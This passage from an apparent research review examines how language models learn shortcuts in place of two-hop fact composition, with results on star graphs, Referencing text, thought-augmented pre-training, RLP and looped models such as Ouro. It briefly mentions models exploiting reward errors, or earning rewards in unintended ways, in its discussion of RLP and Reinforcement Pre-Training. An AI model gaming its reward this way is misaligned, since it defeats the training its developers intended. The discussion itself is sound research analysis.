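To explain the benefit on star graphs, Huang and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer with two attention layers. One of their prompts is "3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3". The first eight numbers encode the links 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, and the last two are the goal (0) and the start (3). The correct next node is 6.

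The trained model finds it by working backward from the goal. At the end of the prompt, its first layer reads the goal, 0, from one place back. At the earlier 0, in the link 6 → 0, the same layer reads the 6 from one place back and stores it there. The second layer then matches the goal to that earlier 0 and outputs the stored 6.

Multi-token prediction helps because the token two places ahead is the goal, which always sits just before the end of the prompt. Predicting it trains the first layer to attend to the previous token without relying on the second layer. With next-token prediction alone, the first layer learns only through the second, which at the start of training spreads its attention evenly over the whole prompt. The right next node is never the token just before the end, so training discourages the first layer from attending to that token.

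Huang and colleagues proved this for training in two stages, where the first layer is fixed before the second is trained. The proof relies on paths so short that the second predicted token is the goal. But they found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five paths of five nodes, so the mechanism may also apply beyond the cases the proof covers.

Multi-token prediction doesn't always work on larger graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), it failed on graphs with five paths of length five, even when the model predicted four tokens at once. Only models trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. The two papers used different models and training setups, which may explain why multi-token prediction looks more reliable in one than in the other.

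Other methods also train models to predict beyond the next token. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) inserts extra tokens into the training text that are used only to predict later text, and a pre-trained GPT-2 fine-tuned this way solved star graphs of several sizes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes only the data, by placing a later part of the path before the answer as a subgoal.

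It is unclear how much any of this would help with factual shortcuts. In these star-graph experiments, the prompt contains every link, whereas to answer the factual question a model has to recall that Japan is the host and that Japan is in Asia. For this reason, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) treats graphs in the prompt separately from graphs stored in a model's weights.

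The shortcuts also work differently. Multi-token prediction discourages a model from relying on the part of the answer it has just seen, but a model that links the Games directly to Asia doesn't need that cue. On the sentence "The next Olympic Games will be in Asia", training the model to predict further ahead would reward it for anticipating "Asia" sooner, and the direct link lets it do that at least as easily as going through Japan.

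## Changes to pre-training on natural text

Researchers have tried several changes to training on ordinary text that might discourage shortcuts, but most have judged the results by benchmark scores. A change that strengthened a shortcut, such as the direct link from the Olympic Games to Asia, could also raise these scores.

### Stating facts indirectly

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) come closest to measuring the shortcut directly, in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They invented 20 countries, gave each a capital, and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. One training text stated every fact plainly in ten wordings. The other, which they call Referencing text, conveyed each fact through a temporary attribute. With real names, a passage might state that London is red, Paris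 is green and Rome is blue, and then that the capital of France is green.

They fine-tuned pre-trained models on one text or the other, then measured how much the word "not" changed the probability of the answer:

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton} \mid \text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the model predicts "Copperton" after "Andoria" and "capital" regardless of what the sentence claims. Models trained on the plain text scored close to 1, much like the edited models that failed on negated questions about Danielle Darrieux. Models trained on the Referencing text scored clearly higher.

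The two-hop questions asked, for instance, which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. The models had to answer without written steps:

| Model | Single facts, plain text | Single facts, Referencing text | Two-hop, plain text | Two-hop, Referencing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 38.8% | 92.5% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 100% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 95.0% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

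Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to breaking the co-occurrence between the entities. It seems at least as likely that referencing text trains models to learn names in a form they can use for a second hop. To predict "green" at the end of the example passage, a model has to work out that the capital of France is Paris and then look up the color of Paris, which is a two-hop question with the second fact in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues suspected that their models had learned each new name in a form they couldn't use for a second hop.

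Paris and France still appear in the same passage, so a corpus search would count them as co-occurring. A useful control would be a text that names the same decoy cities but then states the capital plainly. If this text helped as much, breaking the co-occurrence would be the better explanation.

The researchers repeated the comparison with real facts, using the part of MQuAKE that covers recent changes recorded in Wikipedia. LLaMA 3 8B answered 27% of the multi-hop questions correctly before fine-tuning, 61% after training on plain statements and 75% after training on Referencing text. This test is closer to a change of Olympic host, but the researchers didn't report how many of the remaining wrong answers were the outdated ones.

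Their second method does not require rewriting the text. After fine-tuning a model on plain text, they reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their pre-trained values and trained it again on the same text. They chose these layers because undoing the training layer by layer had suggested that mere associations were mostly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lowest third. The method raised LLaMA 3 8B's score on the MQuAKE questions from 61% to 66%. When the training text was Wikipedia articles, the model's score on a different set of multi-hop questions rose only from 31% to 33%.

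Both methods address facts that a model learns after pre-training. The resets need an earlier version of the model to return to, so they have no obvious equivalent when a model starts from random weights. Zhang and colleagues expect that learning facts efficiently will be harder in that setting. They say that converting general text to the indirect form may require complex rewriting.

### Training on chains of facts

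A developer could also place related facts together, rather than separating entities, so that the text shows how they connect. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, first tried this with small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. They started at a random entity, followed links through the graph and wrote out each fact on the way. The models then had to supply facts missing from the graph. Accuracy was much higher after training on paths of up to five facts than on isolated facts, but usually fell slightly when paths exceeded a certain length.

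For natural language, the researchers continued training existing models on written solutions to mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions. They grouped similar solution steps into 100 clusters and created new sequences by jumping between solutions that passed through the same cluster. Models trained on these sequences for 500 training steps, then fine-tuned normally for 2,000, did better than models fine-tuned for all 2,500. Llama 2 7B averaged 47.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.8% with fine-tuning alone, and the larger 13B model averaged 55.3%, compared with 52.7%. When Llama 2 7B was trained on the new sequences for 1,000 steps, the benefit disappeared on the three mathematics benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned the unnatural jumps between solutions.

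Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so these gains could come from better reasoning or from better shortcuts. Shortcuts are a particular concern with the knowledge-graph paths, because a path from the Olympic Games to Japan and then to Asia puts the Games and Asia in the same paragraph. A model could learn to link the two directly from text intended to teach the connection through Japan. It could then supply a missing fact correctly by using that direct link.

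### Writing the reasoning into the text

Ordinary documents usually leave out the reasoning behind their statements. A language model can write this missing reasoning, which gives another model intermediate steps to learn from.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, had an open model write an expert's thoughts about each document, then trained on the document followed by the thoughts, using normal next-token prediction. They pre-trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents with thoughts. The second model was trained on only about a third as many documents, but it averaged 43.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 26.2% for the first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the second model scored 50.1% and the first scored 19.2%. The researchers estimate that the method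 needs a third as many training tokens to reach a given level of performance.

The benchmarks don't test for shortcuts, and on four of the five the models wrote out their steps. The gains may therefore reflect practice in writing explanations, or knowledge passed on by the model that generated the thoughts. The thoughts also come after the text. If a document states that the next Games will be in Asia, the model has to predict "Asia" before it reaches any thought about Japan, so training rewards the direct link as much as before and the thought only adds an indirect one.

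Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, came closer to changing this. They divided mathematical web pages into chunks and had GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each one. They then placed each thought before or after its chunk at random:

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$$

Here $X$ is the chunk and $Z$ is the thought. The model learns to predict the original text after reading the missing steps when the thought comes first, and to write such thoughts when it comes second. After continued training on this data, TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, scored 25.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It scored 5.7% when trained on the raw text and 19.4% when trained on text that GPT-4o-mini had only rephrased as step-by-step explanations. The model could also improve over at least three rounds by writing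 its own thoughts and training on them.

GPT-4o-mini had seen the text it was explaining, so its thoughts could contain the words that the smaller model had to predict. In the Olympic example, this method could place "The host is Japan, which is in Asia" before "The next Games will be in Asia". The smaller model could then predict the second "Asia" by copying the first. Ruan and colleagues didn't test what their model relied on. One could test this by replacing "Japan" with "France" in a thought that never names the continent and checking whether the prediction changes to "Europe".

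In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a language model chooses suitable places in a passage and inserts thoughts there. A missing step can then come directly before the statement it supports, but the inserted text could still reveal the answer.

### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

A model can also learn to write useful thoughts by trial and error, without examples from another model. In *RLP*, short for Reinforcement Learning Pre-training, the model writes a thought before the next token of an ordinary document. It earns a reward if the thought makes that token more predictable. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define the reward for a thought $c$ in a way that amounts to

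$$r(c) = \log \frac{P(x \mid s, c)}{P_{\text{old}}(x \mid s)}$$

Here $x$ is the true next token and $s$ is the text before it. The top of the fraction is the probability that the model gives $x$ after the thought, and the bottom is the probability that a slightly older, averaged copy of the model gives $x$ without a thought. If the copy gives "Asia" a probability of 0.25 and a thought raises this to 0.5, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A thought that lowers the probability of "Asia" gets a negative reward. For each token, the model writes 16 thoughts, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

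Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this to models that had already completed all or nearly all of their normal pre-training. These are average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Model | Tokens of text used for RLP | Without RLP | With RLP | Advantage after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1 billion | 30.3% | 36.0% | 3.2 points |
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 250 million | 42.8% | 61.3% | 2.8 points |
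| Qwen3 14B | 1 billion | 60.7% | 65.0% | – |

The model generated thoughts for only one random token per document, so it earned rewards on a small fraction of the text. The heavy computation needed for these thoughts doesn't explain the gain. In a separate comparison using equal computation, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 43.4% after RLP on 170 million tokens and 38.0% after ordinary training on 6 billion. Nemotron's gain shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8 after both versions went through the same fine-tuning.

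None of the benchmarks shows whether RLP weakens shortcuts. It could leave them in place or even reinforce them, because the reward depends only on how much a thought helps, not on whether its reasoning is sound. "The Games will be in Asia" could receive as high a reward as "The Games will be in Japan, and Japan is in Asia". If the shorter thought helps more reliably, training will favor it.

When a direct link is strong, a thought can also improve the prediction only slightly. If the model already gives "Asia" a probability of 0.9 without thinking, the reward for even a perfect thought is only $\log(1/0.9)$, or about 0.11, compared with 2.3 if the probability starts at 0.1. RLP therefore does the least to discourage the shortcuts that the model has learned best. It should work better on text that contradicts them. If a new article states that the next Games will be in Europe, a model that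 relies on its old link will predict "Asia", and a thought about France could receive a large reward.

RLP's thoughts can't copy the answer from the document, as GPT-4o-mini's can, because the model writes them before it sees the next token. The averaged copy lags behind the model, partly to make it harder to earn rewards in unintended ways. Neither feature prevents the model from recalling an association.

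The same problem affects *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), an earlier method that rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly after reasoning about it. The method assigns rewards with a simple rule instead of a learned judge, which should reduce the risk that the model exploits errors in the reward. But a model that links the Games directly to Asia earns the reward without exploiting any error, because "Asia" is the correct token.

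*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) presents a prompt-improvement method that penalizes shortcuts of this kind. One model rewrites a question to help another answer it. The first model's reward is $R_{\text{acc}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}$, where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $R_{\text{leak}}$ is 1 if the rewrite makes the answer too easy for a third model to predict. The penalty discourages the first model from including the answer in its rewrite. RLP couldn't use this penalty unchanged, because RLP is meant to make the next token easier to predict. It would need another way to distinguish a thought that supplies a missing step from one that supplies the answer.

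### Looped models at scale

Looping helped small models combine facts by letting them use the same layers for both hops. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) pre-trained language models that ran four layers up to 12 times. On simple reasoning tasks, adding depth through loops improved accuracy about 1.19 times as much as adding it through new layers.

The Ouro models take this much further. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models run all their layers four times, reduced from eight because training became unstable. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3 4B, a non-looped model nearly three times its size. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller Ouro model scored 41% after one loop and 67% after four.

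Differences in training data may account for part of Ouro's advantage over other models. Its last stage of pre-training included many questions with answers, some with written reasoning. Zhu and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models trained on the same data, but only with small models and artificial tasks. Looping didn't let these models store more facts, but it reduced the number of examples they needed to learn to answer three-hop questions.

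They also argue that Ouro's internal reasoning is more faithful than a written chain of thought, because its answers can change from one loop to the next. They asked the model whether pairs of questions had the same meaning. Its answers after the second and fourth loops agreed for only 36% of 1,000 pairs. Two sets of random yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, so the second loop may tend to give the opposite answer to the fourth. The changes show that later loops affect the answer, but not that they work through the intended steps.

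Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, tested Ouro's ability to combine facts more directly. Each prompt described four people, four boxes and four colors, with facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". The question was what color was in Bob's box. The researchers paired everything at random, so no association from pre-training could supply the answer. They checked which of the four colors each model ranked highest after different numbers of loops:

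| Model | Two-hop, after loop 1 | Two-hop, after loop 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 58.3% | 93.8% |
| Ouro 2.6B | 65.3% | 99.5% |

Both models answered at least 95% of the single-hop questions correctly after the first loop, so the extra loops mainly helped them combine facts.

Mu and Wang then examined what the later loops added. In an attention layer, a token's query determines what information it retrieves from earlier tokens. The researchers copied the queries at the end of the prompt from loop 3 into loop 1. Among questions that loop 3 answered correctly, this corrected 90% of the smaller model's early mistakes and 97% of the larger model's. Queries from other prompts corrected less than a quarter of these mistakes.

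In another test, they used the queries from a prompt where Bob had a different box. If the queries carried the answer, the model should have named the color from that other prompt, but it did so at most 13% of the time. It named the color that the current prompt gave for the other prompt's box 45% to 48% of the time. This suggests that the queries often identified the bridge entity, although the larger model sometimes seemed to use the position of a line instead.

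This is good evidence that Ouro can combine facts in a prompt. On more natural questions, inserting the queries had less effect on the larger model and none on the smaller one. The experiment also can't show whether Ouro would stop answering "Asia" if it learned that the Games had moved to France, because that depends on facts stored in its weights.

Looping may also work only if the training text combines facts often enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports that a looped model couldn't combine facts that were never combined in its training text when that text had only 2 or 4 two-hop sentences per atomic fact. Earlier models that shared layers had succeeded with about 7 and 13 such sentences per fact. If this holds for large models, developers would need to know how often natural text combines facts before relying on looping.

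Ordinary transformers can do badly on such questions even after long training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu studied 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens of web text. One test gave three people's birth years and then statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The models had to complete "Bob was born in the year of" without writing any steps. Guessing among the three years would give 33% accuracy. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when Allen-Zhu added 500 unrelated tokens.

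Canon layers, which add direct connections between neighboring tokens, raised the 8-billion-parameter transformer's MMLU score from 60.6% to 62.4%, but the models with Canon layers couldn't reliably answer the two-hop questions either. Ouro, which uses looping, did much better on a similar task, but it also trained on far more text, so looping may not be the reason. Recent large models such as GPT-6 Astra can follow much longer chains, so the failure is not a permanent limit of pre-training. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pre-training, but these 64 training runs didn't test that.

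### Why it is hard to remove shortcuts from a whole corpus

The simplest data-based remedy would be to remove passages that link head and answer entities, but this would also remove facts the model should learn, such as the host of the Games. After Sindlinger and colleagues cut sentences about particular facts from Wikipedia, their retrained model failed on many of those facts.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes a set of Wikipedia paragraphs in which random entities of the same type replace the original ones. The replacements break the co-occurrences but also make many of the statements false. Careful rewriting could keep the facts, but someone would first have to find every passage that needed it.

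A small calculation shows how large that task is. For each possible bridge entity $b$, let $\text{in}(b)$ be the number of facts that lead to it and $\text{out}(b)$ the number that lead from it to other entities. The number of two-hop chains in a knowledge graph is then

$$\sum_b \text{in}(b) \times \text{out}(b)$$

Suppose a graph has 10,000 entities, each with ten facts leading to it and ten leading from it. The graph contains 100,000 atomic facts, but $10{,}000 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000{,}000$ two-hop chains and 10 million three-hop chains. If every entity has three names, checking each two-hop chain for co-occurrence takes nine searches. At one search per second, checking them all takes 104 days. Well-connected entities such as countries can add many more chains.

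Many computers could share the search, so the harder part would be deciding what to do with the results. When Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES, the head and answer of about 68% of their candidate questions appeared together somewhere. At that rate, the modest graph would have 680,000 chains with at least one passage to examine and perhaps rewrite.

Even a complete list of entity pairs would miss other shortcuts, such as the links between sentence patterns and topics that Shaib and colleagues found models relying on. *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar link between knowledge and style. A model learned some facts from text in one style and others from text in another, then failed to recall them when the styles were swapped. One remedy was to rewrite the data so that facts appeared in both styles. The researchers did this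 for only half of the facts from one source, partly because finding and rewriting all of them would take a lot of resources.

Testing a remedy properly is also expensive. Allen-Zhu estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000. Comparing a rewritten corpus with a control corpus, with three training runs for each, would cost about $600,000, not counting the rewriting. If cost is proportional to parameters times tokens, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would cost about a sixtieth as much per run. But Allen-Zhu found that differences between architectures can almost disappear at that scale, and differences between training texts might too.

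Even the expensive comparison might be inconclusive. If models of this size can barely combine two facts given in the prompt, removing their shortcuts could lower their scores without teaching them to reason. The experiment needs a model that can already combine facts, or training that develops this ability while removing the shortcuts.

Researchers could reduce the cost by adding invented facts to a natural corpus. They could randomly assign thousands of two-hop chains to different versions of the text. For some chains, the head and answer would appear together, while for others the text would give only the atomic facts, plainly or indirectly. They could then compare all the versions in one training run, without removing any real knowledge from the corpus. After training, they could change one fact in each chain and count how often the model kept its old answer. RLP and looping affect every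 fact the model learns, so testing them would still take separate training runs.
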